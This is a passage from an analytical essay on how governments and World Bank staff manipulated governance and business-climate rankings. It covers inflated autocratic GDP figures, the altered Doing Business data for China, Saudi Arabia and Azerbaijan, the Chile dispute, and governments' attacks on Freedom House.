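A score is much easier to manipulate when few people contribute to it. If seven people answer a question and the publisher uses the middle answer, officials would have to win over four of them to be sure of controlling the result. In the economies with only one or two respondents, a phone call to each might be enough.

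Outsiders had no good way to detect interference. The Bank didn't publish the individual answers or document how it reconciled conflicting ones. The *Doing Business* team told the reviewers that scores came from a dialogue between staff and contributors, with input from governments and the Bank's management. Readers of the published score couldn't tell an honest correction from a number that the government knew to be wrong.

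### False official statistics

When an index uses official statistics, a government can sometimes raise its score by falsifying them. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from data on economic growth. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared countries' reported gross domestic product (GDP) with the amount of light satellites recorded at night. Places usually get brighter as their economies grow, and a statistical office can't easily fake a satellite image.

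The comparison covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and used *Freedom in the World* to measure how authoritarian each one was, according to a research summary of the same title from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. Martinez found that the same increase in light went with more reported GDP growth in autocracies than in democracies. His main estimate is that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent, so that true growth of 2 percent becomes 2.7 percent in official figures.

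This adds up over time. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year for 21 years ends up about 52 percent larger, compared with 75 percent larger at 2.7 percent a year. The correction also changes which countries look successful. In an interview for the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance* (2022), Martinez said that democracies made up only five of the 20 fastest-growing economies in the official data, but ten after his adjustment.

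Autocracies might report more growth for the same amount of light because they have different industries or use electricity differently, not because they lie. Martinez controlled for many such differences and the result remained. He also checked whether the excess growth appeared where a government would have a motive and an opportunity to invent it. An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?* (2018), found that the excess was larger in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country had become ineligible for foreign aid. A government that needs to look poor to qualify for aid may have less reason to exaggerate its growth, which would explain the last result.

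The kinds of figures that were inflated also suggest deliberate manipulation. In the interview, Martinez said that autocracies avoided inflating trade figures, which third parties can check. The inflation was concentrated in public investment and the government's own consumption, for which outsiders have no matching records. Bad record-keeping could explain part of this, since mistakes also last longest where nobody checks, but it is harder to see why record-keeping would get worse before elections.

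Poor countries can also mismeasure growth unintentionally. *Why Is Growth in Developing Countries So Hard to Measure?* (2021) lists limited statistical capacity, outdated data and methods, large farming and informal sectors, and too little information on prices. These problems could make a growth figure too high or too low. The 35 percent estimate is an average across many countries, so it can't show that any particular government falsified its data.

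Democracies over-report growth too. In a separate study using night lights, Chan, of Queensland University of Technology, found that when they did, support for the incumbent tended to rise afterwards. An overstatement of about 1 percent went with an increase of about 0.5 percent in the share of people who intended to vote for the incumbent. This suggests that elected governments also have something to gain from false figures, though it doesn't prove that the figures caused the rise in support.

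### What a gap between law and practice can show

For business rules, too, official figures can be compared with an independent source. *How Business is Done and the 'Doing Business' Indicators* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2010) compares the times in *Doing Business* for operating permits, construction permits and imports with those firms reported in the World Bank's Enterprise Surveys in more than 100 countries.

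The two sources gave very different times. The median *Doing Business* time for a construction permit was 210 days, while firms reported an average of 59. In Ecuador, the official steps for starting a business took 65 days. Among 265 firms there that reported getting an operating licence, the fastest tenth needed no more than a day, and nine in ten needed 60 days or less. Kar and colleagues give a similar example from India in 2014, where a construction permit should have taken about 180 days but firms reported an average of 33.

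Most of the gap must have a cause other than gaming. A government that games a ranking wants the official figure to look better than reality, but here the official figures looked much worse.

In *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (2015), Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett later described that cause as "deals" in place of "rules". When a state can't or won't enforce a strict law, a firm's outcome depends on whom it knows and whom it pays. The 2010 comparison found this pattern across countries, with strict rules mostly hurting firms without connections. As the official time for a construction permit rose from 77 to 601 days, the predicted time rose by only 2.7 days for a favoured firm (one faster than three quarters of the others), but by 130 days for a firm among the slowest tenth.

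Research on Africa supports the same explanation. Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett (2010), in *Deals versus Rules*, found that the gap between law and practice grew with the formal burden, and that firms that escaped the official costs still paid to avoid them. Kar and colleagues found that in states with little capacity to enforce their laws, stricter rules were associated with more firms getting permits in under 15 days. These patterns could arise without anyone in government thinking about a ranking. For example, officials may give up on a procedure they don't have the staff to carry out.

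Changes over time should be more revealing, because a government gaming the ranking would cut the official number of days while firms waited as long as before. In countries with more than one Enterprise Survey, Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett found that when the official time fell, firms' waits were as likely to lengthen as to shorten. This is the best evidence that scores could rise without any reduction in how long firms actually wait.

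Even so, a government that reforms honestly could produce the same result. If firms already get their permits in 33 days through deals, cutting the legal time from 180 days to 90 would not help most of them. The two sources also measure different things, and firms that gave up or never applied have no waiting time to report.

The World Bank's own research couldn't settle the matter either. To justify its indicators, the Bank cited academic papers showing that countries with better scores also did better in other respects, such as trade or lending. Alfaro and colleagues found that only one of these papers tested whether the outcome changed when a country's score did. They also cite a review by two World Bank economists, Bruhn and McKenzie, of a decade of reforms to make it easier and cheaper for very small firms to register. Most of those reforms were presumably sincere, but the two economists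 found that they had produced at most a modest increase in formal firms.

To show intent, an investigator would need evidence of what officials knew and did, such as an instruction to a contributor or a plan to exempt every firm except the type in the questionnaire. A pattern like the one in Martinez's growth figures, where the errors grow before elections and are absent from figures that outsiders can check, can also make an innocent explanation less likely. A slow permit office in a country with a fast permit law is much weaker evidence, because an underfunded reform can produce the same result.

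## How Doing Business data were altered

Like governments, World Bank staff changed *Doing Business* figures without changing anything for businesses. In 2017 and 2019, they altered four countries' data after colleagues had reviewed it. They wanted to make China and Saudi Arabia look better and Azerbaijan look worse, and the United Arab Emirates' data changed as a side effect. This was data manipulation rather than gaming, because the people who produced the ranking broke its method to get the results they wanted.

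The fullest account comes from WilmerHale, an American law firm that the Bank hired in January 2021 to find out who had changed the data and why. Reviews inside the Bank had already established which figures were wrong, so the firm didn't recheck the data. For *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) collected about five million documents, reviewed the 80,000 that looked most relevant, and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. The main gap in their evidence is phone messages, because the Bank wipes employees' phones when they leave or get a new one.

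### China in the 2018 edition

In 2017 the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital. Its leaders worried that at least one major shareholder would reduce its commitment, and that China and others were uneasy about how the Bank would recalculate their ownership shares. Jim Yong Kim, the president, and Kristalina Georgieva, the chief executive, oversaw the capital campaign. Georgieva later told the investigators that the Bank would have been in "very deep trouble" if it had missed its goals.

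China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition. From May 2017, senior Chinese officials repeatedly told Kim and others that this rank didn't reflect their reforms. Kim replied that the method might need an update, but he encouraged them to make reforms that would count under the existing method. He said he gave the same answer to every government that complained.

The contacts became more frequent in the month before publication. China's executive director on the Bank's board told staff that everyone would be relieved if the rank improved. On 14 October another senior official had dinner with Georgieva and described her as responsible for ensuring that the report acknowledged China's reforms.

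By then the *Doing Business* team had calculated the new ranking, and China had dropped to 85th. Its score had gone up, but nearby countries had improved more. The senior director of the Bank's research department explained this by email to one of Kim's aides, who had complained that China was not "coming out OK". On 16 October a leader of the team approved the report, with China in 85th place, and authorised sending it to the printer.

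Kim's aides met the team's leaders the next day and asked how to improve China's rank. According to one manager, the leaders answered that the data were accurate and that the Bank should publish them. The aides still told them to calculate how China would rank if its data included Hong Kong, which the ranking treated as a separate economy and placed 5th. China would have risen to 70th and become the only country in the report with data from three cities. One aide asked about adding Macao as well, but the team had never collected data there.

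Georgieva took charge on 18 October and ruled out the Hong Kong option for political reasons. One of the team's leaders then suggested that, for countries with data from two cities, the Bank could use the better city's score instead of the usual weighted average. The senior director reported the next day that this would lift competing countries along with China. Paul Romer, the Bank's chief economist until January 2018, raises the possibility in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that the staff suggested the change because they expected it to fail.

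The senior director recommended going back to the real numbers and adding a long explanation of China's progress. Instead, according to the investigators, Georgieva asked Simeon Djankov, a founder of *Doing Business* and her adviser at the time, to see the report through to publication. A small group of the team's leaders then looked for Chinese data points that were open to "reasonable question" and that they could change with the "least damage" to other data.

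A Chinese law on secured transactions, which are loans backed by collateral, was especially useful to the group. The team had withheld some of the available points because experts disagreed about the law's effect, and that disagreement gave it a plausible excuse to award them now. Because the law was unique to China, the change affected no other country's score. The group made two further changes, to the indicators on starting a business and paying taxes. The alterations included cuts to the estimated time that firms needed to comply with regulations.

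The changes raised China's score by less than one point out of 100, enough to return it to 78th, its rank the year before. Since a country's total was the average of ten topic scores, the group needed only about eight extra points across three topics. When its members sent Djankov the proposed changes, he replied, "Excellent work. Please go ahead with report publication." The Bank published the report on 31 October. Readers had no reason to suspect anything, because China's unchanged rank attracted less attention than a rise would have.

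### Saudi Arabia, Jordan and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition

Saudi officials complained to Kim in September 2018 that the 2019 edition had failed to recognise many of their reforms. A year later, the team drafted the list of most improved economies that the Bank would publish alongside the ranking. Jordan came first and Saudi Arabia second in the draft.

Djankov, by then a director in the research department, told the team to find a way to remove Jordan from first place. One manager recalled him saying that the report wouldn't be credible if it named Jordan the top reformer, because the country was under economic and social pressure. This was a weak reason, since the list measured changes in business rules, and a country under pressure can still change its rules.

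He first sent an employee to Jordan to check whether its reforms were real. The employee reported that the data were correct, so the team looked for ways to raise Saudi Arabia's score instead. On 30 September 2019, the team raised Saudi Arabia's score on an index of legal rights from 3 to 4 out of 12 and reduced its estimate of the time firms needed to comply with a new value added tax. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) had a similar tax system, so the team changed the UAE's estimate too.

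Azerbaijan's score was lowered instead. In August 2019, Djankov told the team to examine the country's data because he suspected that its government had improperly influenced the people who answered the Bank's questionnaires. His suspicion was reasonable in principle, since Alfaro and colleagues later heard of several governments doing this. The team confirmed the large majority of the reforms, but Djankov overruled it and had the reforms in three topics "frozen", so that they didn't count. Azerbaijan lost nearly two points and its place among the top improvers.

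Djankov also brought forward a change to the scoring of the indicator on protecting minority investors. The team had planned to consult governments and introduce the change in a later edition, but he put it into effect within weeks of learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. The Bank's managers later called the new scoring technically sound, and it applied to every country. A publisher can therefore hurt one government with a defensible method by choosing when to adopt it.

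### The corrected figures

The Bank published its own review of the data in December 2020. Lokmat Times' *China's position in World Bank doing business report slumps by 7 places* (2020) gives the review's figures for all four countries. Each corrected rank is calculated with every other country's published data unchanged.

| Country and edition | Topics with altered data | Published score and rank | Corrected score and rank |
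|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | Starting a business, getting credit, paying taxes | 65.3 (78th) | 64.5 (85th) |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | Getting credit, paying taxes | 71.6 (62nd) | 70.9 (63rd) |
| United Arab Emirates, 2020 | Paying taxes | 80.9 (16th) | 80.8 (16th) |
| Azerbaijan, 2020 | Getting electricity, enforcing contracts, trading across borders | 76.7 (34th) | 78.5 (28th) |

The alterations raised China's score by 0.8 points and Saudi Arabia's by 0.7, but China rose seven places and Saudi Arabia only one, so China must have had many more countries just above it. Saudi Arabia's rank mattered much less than its first place on the list of improvers. Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* (2020) reported that Saudi Arabia would have lost that place after the correction, and that Azerbaijan would have been among the top ten improvers.

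The review found nine altered data points. Each edition used about 490,000, so a statistical test for manipulation across all countries would almost certainly have missed them. The Bank learned of them only because its own staff reported them.

Bank staff altered the data, but press coverage sometimes blamed the countries. Lokmat Times, using agency copy, began its report by saying that China and three other countries had submitted altered data. One of the three was Azerbaijan, which had lost six places because of the manipulation.

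### Who ordered the changes

Machen and colleagues attributed the changes to the Bank's leaders and staff. They wrote that readers shouldn't infer any inappropriate conduct by Chinese or other government officials, who often had a legitimate interest in their countries' ranks. Their account shows Chinese officials asking for credit for reforms, but not for false numbers. The Bank badly wanted the Chinese government's cooperation at the time, and its own leaders and staff changed the data. A government with that kind of leverage may be able to get a better rank without making an improper request.

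The evidence is strongest on the alterations and on Djankov's approval of them, which is recorded in an email the investigators have. It is weaker on what Kim and Georgieva wanted or ordered, because it relies more on what other people remembered and inferred.

Kim acknowledged meeting Chinese officials about the ranking and asking his staff to find out where China would place. The investigators found no proof that he directly ordered anyone to make illegitimate changes. He suggested that his aides might have taken his wish for information as an instruction to improve the rank, but also said they were unlikely to have acted on their own. He vaguely remembered talk of adding Hong Kong, Taiwan or Macao to China's data, which he described as informal and probably a joke.

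According to the investigators, Georgieva applied pressure herself. The senior director told them that she had thanked him for doing his "bit for multilateralism", which he took to mean not angering China during the capital talks. She also drove to a *Doing Business* manager's home on the weekend before publication to collect a printed copy of the report, and thanked the manager for helping resolve the problem with China's rank. Georgieva told the investigators that she had never visited there before or since, and couldn't recall why she hadn't had the report delivered to her office.

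She denied asking Djankov to get involved. When the findings came out, she was managing director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and she said in a statement released by the IMF (2021) that she disagreed "fundamentally" with them as they related to her role.

Djankov claimed he had played no part in revising the 2018 edition and couldn't remember the email approving it. He said he had been in London for most of the period, but the Bank's door records showed he was in its Washington offices shortly before publication. He said two senior officials in the Middle East department had prompted the change for Saudi Arabia in the 2020 edition, which both denied. He acknowledged rushing the new scoring for minority investors and conceded that this might have been a mistake. He also said a manager had decided to freeze Azerbaijan's reforms, but several witnesses contradicted him, and the investigators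 didn't believe him. They found no evidence that the president's office or any board member was involved in the changes to the 2020 edition.

Shanta Devarajan, whom Romer's timeline identifies as the senior director, later disputed the findings in public. The investigators wrote that he had acknowledged "judgment calls" by the team's leaders that pushed the data in a certain direction for geopolitical reasons. But Lawder and Shalal (2021), in *Economist magazine calls for Georgieva to quit IMF*, reported that Devarajan said he never felt any pressure to change China's scores and called the charge against Georgieva "beyond credulity". He could have felt no pressure himself and still seen that others moved the figures for political reasons, but his objection weakens the case against Georgieva more than a denial from someone uninvolved would.

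The IMF's executive board had to decide whether to keep Georgieva as managing director. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen's Call with IMF Managing Director* (2021) records that Yellen told Georgieva on 11 October that the investigation raised serious issues and that a thorough review by the board had been essential. The board held two long discussions with the WilmerHale lawyers and two with Georgieva, according to the text of its decision on the news site BM.GE. Kurtenbach's *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated* (2021) reports that the board concluded that its review "did not conclusively demonstrate" an improper role and expressed full confidence in her. The board could have used that wording even if it thought the allegations were plausible or likely.

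### Why the controls failed

On the Doing Business team, a topic leader, a data reviewer and a data manager were each supposed to approve every country's figures. The team then sent the draft around the whole Bank for comment, in what was called the Bank-wide review, and made corrections before publication. All nine alterations were made after the draft had gone out for this review, when fewer people were looking at the figures.

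The World Bank's internal auditors examined this system in *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020). They found 112 changes across the 2018, 2019 and 2020 editions that were made after the draft had circulated. None had documented approval from the managers above the *Doing Business* team. The team hadn't adequately recorded a reason for nine of the changes, the same nine that staff had reported.

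Better compliance with the three required approvals wouldn't have been enough to prevent the manipulation. Before the 2018 draft circulated, about 37 percent of the records lacked at least one documented approval. Two years later, only one record out of 2,221 did, but data were still manipulated. Across both editions, five of the nine altered data points went through all three approvals. The people responsible for catching false figures worked in the same team, under the same managers, as the people who had entered them.

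Administrators locked the data once the draft was ready, but 11 users, including analysts and technical support staff, could unlock a country's data. The software did not alert senior managers when someone did so, and it kept no record. In the final stages, the team also relied on spreadsheets in which it could change a formula without leaving an automatic trace.

The auditors gave the working environment their worst rating, "critical". Of the 15 team members they interviewed, nine said that someone had pressured them, directly or indirectly, to manipulate data, and eight said they had done it. These proportions may not hold for the whole team of about 60, because the auditors may have sought out the people who knew most. The eight who admitted manipulating data were the same people who reported the irregularities in June 2020.

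They waited so long mainly because they were afraid. In 2017 managers told ordinary staff that the instruction came from the top of the Bank, and employees thought they could lose their jobs if they refused. Nearly every employee the investigators spoke to described the team under Djankov as a bad or frightening place to work. He had told a team meeting that he had connections in the ethics office and would find out if anyone complained about him. Several employees said they had lost a promotion or a senior post because they refused his wishes.

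Consultants on short contracts had even more to lose, because some of them could stay in the United States only if their contracts were renewed. Djankov left the Bank in April 2020, according to Romer. That month, staff anonymously raised concerns about the data in a survey, and the acting chief economist wrote to the team to ask about any past or present pressure. The formal reports followed two months later.

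Even an employee willing to challenge a manager would have had trouble naming the rule the manager had broken. Djankov defended the freeze on Azerbaijan's reforms by citing the "Uzbekistan Protocol", an unwritten rule that supposedly let the team hold back suspicious reforms. Others on the team said they knew of no such established rule. One manager recalled that several senior officials had jointly decided to freeze Uzbekistan's data. Staff also believed that the Bank prohibited announcing and applying a change of method in the same edition, but none could produce a written rule.

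### Paid advisory services

The Bank also had a financial interest in the results, because some governments paid it for advice on their scores. Alfaro and colleagues were concerned about this conflict of interest, as were most of the employees the investigators interviewed.

Saudi Arabia had signed several large advisory contracts with the Bank. In a speech there in January 2019, Djankov predicted that the Bank's advice would bring the country big gains in *Doing Business*. Saudi Arabia's first place on the list of improvers made his prediction look correct and gave its government a visible result from the advice it had paid for. The investigators considered it likely that he wanted to reward Saudi Arabia for its importance to the Bank, including these contracts. They inferred this from the circumstances and didn't claim that anyone had agreed to exchange a fee for a score.

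Members of the *Doing Business* team said that colleagues who advised governments for the Bank lobbied them to recognise those governments' reforms. For a time, *Doing Business* employees also worked on advisory projects. The Bank barred them from scoring a country on indicators they had advised it about, but several employees said that conflicts of interest were impossible to avoid. The research department later ended these dual roles.

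An adviser can cause this problem without being greedy. The Bank wanted to show its members that its advice worked, and a higher rank was convenient proof. After the 2018 edition, the Bank's senior leaders worked with Chinese officials to set up advisory projects aimed at China's results. In April 2020 the World Bank (2020) credited its technical assistance with helping China climb from 78th to 31st in two years. But 78th was the altered rank. China had climbed 54 places from its correct rank of 85th, rather than 47, so the manipulation made the Bank's later work there look slightly less successful.

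### The dispute over Chile

In January 2018, less than three months after the altered rank for China came out, Romer told the *Wall Street Journal* that changes to his own institution's method had unfairly lowered Chile's rank under its socialist president, Michelle Bachelet. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Doing Business Index is being recalibrated* (2018), he said that the political motivations of Bank staff might have tainted Chile's results and promised to recalculate at least four years of rankings.

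Chile ranked 34th in 2014, the year Bachelet took office. It then fell to 41st, 48th and 57th before rising to 55th in the 2018 edition, according to BusinessLIVE (2018). Romer apologised to Chile, and Bachelet said her government would formally request an investigation.

Romer then published a comparison that applied the old method to the whole period. According to Mother Jones' *Paul Romer Explains the “Doing Business” Ranking FUBAR* (2018), Chile's published ranking improved under Bachelet's conservative predecessor and declined under her. With the old method, it would have declined under the conservative and stayed roughly level under her. Whatever the reason for the change in method, it reversed which government looked better.

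One defender of the changes told Quartz by email that the claim they had targeted Chile was "wholly without merit". According to a post on the World Bank's research blog, an outside assessment in 2013 had recommended a broader set of indicators, and the Bank then consulted extensively before adding or revising measures of gender differences, reliable electricity and cross-border trade. This reasonably explains why the method changed at all. It would also explain why the changes moved dozens of other countries up or down, as the Center for Global Development, a think tank, found.

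Romer retracted his remarks after Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, publicly rebuked him, and he soon resigned. The Bank commissioned an outside audit. *On the Integrity of the “Ease of Doing Business” Indicators* (Morck and Shou, 2018) examined the raw data and calculations behind Chile's figures in the 2015, 2016 and 2017 editions. Such an audit can find altered numbers, but it is less suited to establishing why staff preferred one formula to another.

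In *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, Center for Global Development researchers Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa said Romer's theory of a conspiracy was probably wrong, but that the ranking's numbers still weren't credible. Romer has since argued that the later scandal proved him right to worry about how easily someone inside the Bank could manipulate a rank.

He is right that the opportunity existed, but that doesn't prove Chile's results were manipulated. With China, investigators could point to specific figures, a known target and an email of approval. The evidence on Chile is a pattern in the results, which an honest revision could also produce. The rushed change to the minority investor indicator in 2019 shows that a Bank official was capable of timing a general change to hurt one country, but not that anyone had done so to Chile a few years earlier.

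### The pause and the closure

The World Bank disclosed the irregularities on 27 August 2020 in its *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020). The Bank paused the next edition, ordered a check of late data changes in the previous five reports, and asked its internal auditors to examine the whole process.

The pause gave long-standing opponents of the ranking a new chance to criticize it. Igoe (2020), in *Data concerns reopen debate over World Bank Doing Business rankings*, found that some of them objected mainly to its emphasis on deregulation, so accurate data wouldn't have satisfied them. Michael Klein, a former Bank vice president who had overseen the launch of *Doing Business*, replied that the project was fundamentally sound and should continue, although he thought the Bank should reconsider the overall ranking.

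At first the Bank also planned to continue Doing Business, and when it released the corrected figures in December 2020, it said it would publish the 2021 edition in the coming months (World Bank, 2020). Bloomberg reported that the edition was due in March. But in its review, the Bank had not named those responsible or their motives, and it hired WilmerHale in January 2021.

The World Bank never published the 2021 edition. On 16 September 2021 it released the WilmerHale report and announced the end of *Doing Business*. The World Bank (2021) said that trust in its research was vital and that it had considered the new findings along with all the earlier audits and reviews, but it didn't say which of them led to the decision. It promised a new approach to assessing the business climate. Its archive still offers the World Bank's historical data up to the 2020 edition, with the nine altered figures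 corrected.

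## How governments attack Freedom House, and whether the charges of bias hold up

China could complain about its *Doing Business* rank through its own director on the World Bank's board. Freedom House gives governments no such access, so those that dislike its ratings mostly complain in public. A few have also punished the organisation or its president. V-Dem, a Swedish university project, has faced similar complaints.

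Officials usually complain of bias, by which they may mean that the publisher has an interest in the result, that its scores favour certain countries on average, or that it has scored their own country wrongly. Proving one of these charges doesn't prove the others, because a publisher with an obvious interest can still produce accurate scores, and a ranking may be fair on average but wrong about one country.

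### India's rebuttal

On 3 March 2021 Freedom House lowered India's score from 71 to 67 and its status from Free to Partly Free. Two days later India's Ministry of Information and Broadcasting called the report "misleading, incorrect and misplaced", according to Firstpost's *Centre terms Freedom House report as 'misleading, incorrect'* (2021).

India had narrowly lost its Free status. Freedom House converts the totals for political rights and civil liberties into ratings from 1 (best) to 7, and a country is Free if the two ratings average 2.5 or lower. India had 34 of 40 points for political rights in both years, which gave it a 2. Its civil liberties points fell from 37 of 60 to 33, which moved its civil liberties rating from 3 to 4 and the average from 2.5 to 3. A civil liberties rating of 3 requires at least 35 points, so India would have stayed Free with two more.

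The ministry began by writing that parties other than the national ruling party governed many Indian states, after free and fair elections run by an independent body. This was a reasonable defence of India's political rights score, which Freedom House hadn't lowered. The ministry then answered seven specific criticisms, which the news site India Whispers reprinted in full.

| Freedom House's criticism | The ministry's main answer | Does it address the evidence? |
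|---|---|---|
| Discrimination against Muslims, and the Delhi riots | The Constitution guarantees equality, and the police acted fairly | Partly: it disputes what the police did but gives no details |
| Sedition charges against critics | State governments are responsible for policing | No: it says only who is responsible |
| Hardship among migrant workers during the Covid-19 lockdown | The government gave free food to about 800 million people and funded jobs | Partly: relief could have reduced the hardship |
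| Threats to human rights groups | A 1993 law set up a national human rights commission | No: it describes the law |
| Pressure on academics and journalists | The Constitution protects free speech, and the government sent the states an advisory on journalists' safety | Mostly no |
| Internet shutdowns | Senior officials must authorise each one, and a committee reviews it | No: it defends the shutdowns |
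| Amnesty International's frozen assets | Amnesty lacked permission to receive foreign money and disguised its transfers | Yes |

The ministry's answer on Amnesty was its strongest. It wrote that Amnesty had received permission to take foreign donations only once, in December 2000, and that successive governments had refused it since. It also accused Amnesty's British arm of sending money to four Indian entities and misclassifying it as investment. If that was true, the government had a reason unrelated to Amnesty's criticism for freezing the group's assets. An analyst could check each of these claims, but even if they were all true, the government could still have been enforcing a valid law mainly against its critics.

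The ministry's answer on the riots made a factual claim, but that claim is disputed. The Wire's *‘Misleading, Incorrect, Misplaced’: Centre Reacts to India’s Downgrading in Think Tank Report* says that, according to several reports, the Delhi police favoured Hindu perpetrators, and adds that investigators concentrated on activists who opposed a new citizenship law. The ministry gave no figures on arrests and prosecutions, though these would have helped its case. The reprinted release dates the riots to January 2019, but ThePrint's *‘Misleading, incorrect’ — govt issues point-by-point rebuttal to ‘partly free’ tag for India* gives the correct date, February 2020.

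Most of the other answers cited laws, and Freedom House gives countries little credit for laws that officials ignore. The argument about state governments might excuse the ministers in Delhi, but Freedom House rates the conditions people live under, whichever level of government caused them.

A foreign ministry spokesman also called Freedom House's political judgements "as inaccurate and distorted as their maps", and the finance minister said it should get India's map right first. According to The Wire, they probably meant a map in a Freedom House tweet that left out Jammu and Kashmir and Ladakh. Freedom House scored Indian-administered Kashmir separately from the rest of India, which may explain the omission. The map was irrelevant to the civil liberties score, but complaining about it probably worked better with voters than citing the rules on internet shutdowns, because anyone could look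 at the map and take offence.

The rebuttal didn't restore India's status. Freedom House still rated the country Partly Free in its 2026 edition, as The Wire's *India and the Global Democratic Backslide* reported.

### Complaints from Hungary and Cambodia

Hungary's government has accused Freedom House of double standards. This complaint is better than most because people can test it by looking for two countries where the facts are similar but the scores differ.

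The 2026 edition partly tests whether Freedom House singles out Hungary. Hungary scored 65 and was the only European Union member rated Partly Free, according to the Bulgarian business site Investor.bg's *България е сред свободните страни с най-рязко влошаване на оценката за свободата*. But Freedom House also took three points from Bulgaria, after vote buying and fraud in a series of elections, and two from Italy, partly because the government had weakened anti-corruption safeguards and tried to restrict NGOs that work on migration. So it does penalise other EU members for conduct of the kind it criticises in Hungary.

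That doesn't rule out a double standard, because Freedom House could still mark Hungary down more than Italy for the same offence. To find out, a critic would have to compare the countries' scores on each of the 25 questions and read the reasons for them. This has become harder since 2025 because Freedom House now publishes shorter country reports.

Cambodia complained in 2019 that Freedom House had measured only politics. This is largely true, and Freedom House doesn't claim otherwise. The civil liberties questions cover free expression and fair trials, among other things, but a country gets no points for rising incomes or better hospitals. A government may sincerely think those matter more, but objecting to the choice of subject gives no reason to think Cambodia's score for political rights and civil liberties was too low.

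### Sanctions and bans

Some governments have used their legal powers against Freedom House. On 10 August 2020 China announced sanctions on Michael Abramowitz, the president of Freedom House, along with six members of Congress and the heads of four other American organisations that promote democracy or human rights. The foreign ministry accused all 11 of "behaving egregiously" over Hong Kong and said it was responding to American sanctions on 11 Chinese officials, according to Wang's *11 in US sanctioned for Hong Kong meddling* (2020) in the state-owned *China Daily*.

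Abramowitz gave much the same explanation in Freedom House's *Hong Kong* (2020), calling the sanctions "simple retaliation" for the American ones. Neither side linked the sanctions to China's score. Their practical effect is unclear, since Freedom House's *Democracy and Human Rights Organizations Respond to Threat of Chinese Government Sanctions* (2020) still described them as "threatened" two days later.

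Russia went further on 7 May 2024, when its Prosecutor General's Office declared Freedom House an "undesirable" organisation. The designation effectively bans anyone from working for the group or having links with it, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Bans US-Funded Rights Group Freedom House* (2024). Prosecutors said Freedom House promoted American dominance, discredited the Russian army and called for more help for Ukraine, according to Interfax's *Russian Prosecutor General's Office declares U.S. Freedom House NGO undesirable*. They also accused it of supporting the Russian opposition, but their stated reasons didn't include Russia's rating.

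Both governments were reacting to what Freedom House does besides publishing ratings. It campaigns on foreign policy and funds activists in more than 30 countries, which gives a hostile government grounds to act against it without disputing a score. Low scores may have made China and Russia more willing to act, but Hong Kong and Ukraine fit the timing and the stated reasons much better.

Governments with very low scores also have little to lose by antagonising Freedom House, because their scores are unlikely to fall much further. China, for example, scored 9 out of 100 in the 2026 edition.

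A ban puts people inside the country at the most risk. An analyst in Washington can keep scoring Russia from published sources, but a Russian lawyer or journalist who answers the analyst's questions now takes a legal risk. There appears to be no public record of Russia or China punishing anyone for helping to score *Freedom in the World*, but Freedom House and the people concerned would have good reasons to keep such cases quiet. Sources may also stop talking before anyone is punished, and a publisher can't easily tell how much information it is missing.

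### The loss of American funding

The US government did more damage to Freedom House's finances than any other government. In 2024 the organisation, which is based in the US, received $80 million in US government grants, 88 percent of its revenue, as Chen reported for Reuters. On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Donald Trump issued an executive order that froze all programmes funded by American foreign aid.

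The freeze and the terminations that followed ended more than 80 percent of its programmes and activities, and Freedom House laid off a large part of its staff. It stopped producing *Nations in Transit*, a yearly study of democracy in Central and Eastern Europe and Eurasia published since 1995. *Freedom on the Net*, its report on internet freedom in 72 countries, lost a State Department grant that paid for half its budget. The website for its database of protests in China was offline for several months, until private donors paid to restore it in June 2025.

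*Freedom in the World* takes no government money, but the cuts to Freedom House's government funding still hurt the report. Freedom House moved some of its general funds away from the report to cover other costs. It also laid off staff who had split their time between the report and government-funded projects. Refusing money from one source therefore only partly protects a ranking if the ranking shares staff and overheads with the publisher's other work.

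The cuts don't appear to have been a response to Freedom House's scores, because they covered the whole field, including election assistance around the world. Global Democracy Coalition's *When Aid Fades* (2025) counted more than 1,600 terminated grants for democracy, human rights and related work, worth over $14 billion. These were almost 70 percent of all such American awards, and included 97 percent of those from USAID, the main aid agency.

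The timing also suggests that the freeze was not retaliation for a lower score. Freedom House published its three-point cut to the American score in March 2026, 14 months after the freeze. The score for 2024, the last full year before Trump returned, had risen by a point. Trump might have resented older scores, since the country lost six points between 2016 and 2020, but there is no public evidence that this influenced the freeze.

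Even so, the episode shows how vulnerable the organisation was. Whatever the motive, a single government could remove most of its income at once.

### Whether the publisher has an interest

Before 2025, critics could reasonably say that Freedom House, with 88 percent of its revenue coming from the US government, had an interest in pleasing it. But its score for the United States fell from 94 in 2010 to 84 in 2024, while the funding continued. This is decent evidence against simple favouritism towards the United States. It is weaker evidence against favouritism towards American allies, whose scores attract less attention in the United States.

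Freedom House may now have an interest in judging the United States harshly. It has lost most of its programmes because of the Trump administration, has publicly criticised the cuts and depends more on private donors, some of whom probably dislike the administration. Freedom House's *The Growing Shadow of Autocracy* (2026) criticises the aid cuts again in its key findings, but it attributes the lower American score to a dysfunctional legislature, executive dominance, pressure on free expression and weaker safeguards against corruption. A reader may still wonder whether analysts whose colleagues had lost their jobs could judge the administration calmly.

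V-Dem's money comes from more places. *US downgraded in democracy index as press freedom concerns grow* (Stelter 2026) lists several Swedish institutions, the European Commission, the World Bank and the US National Science Foundation among its funders. Right-wing critics sometimes call it "Soros-funded" because the investor George Soros's foundation is also on the list. That label is accurate but incomplete, and "World Bank-funded" would be equally accurate. A donor who supplies a small part of an organization's budget has less influence over it than one who supplies 88 percent.

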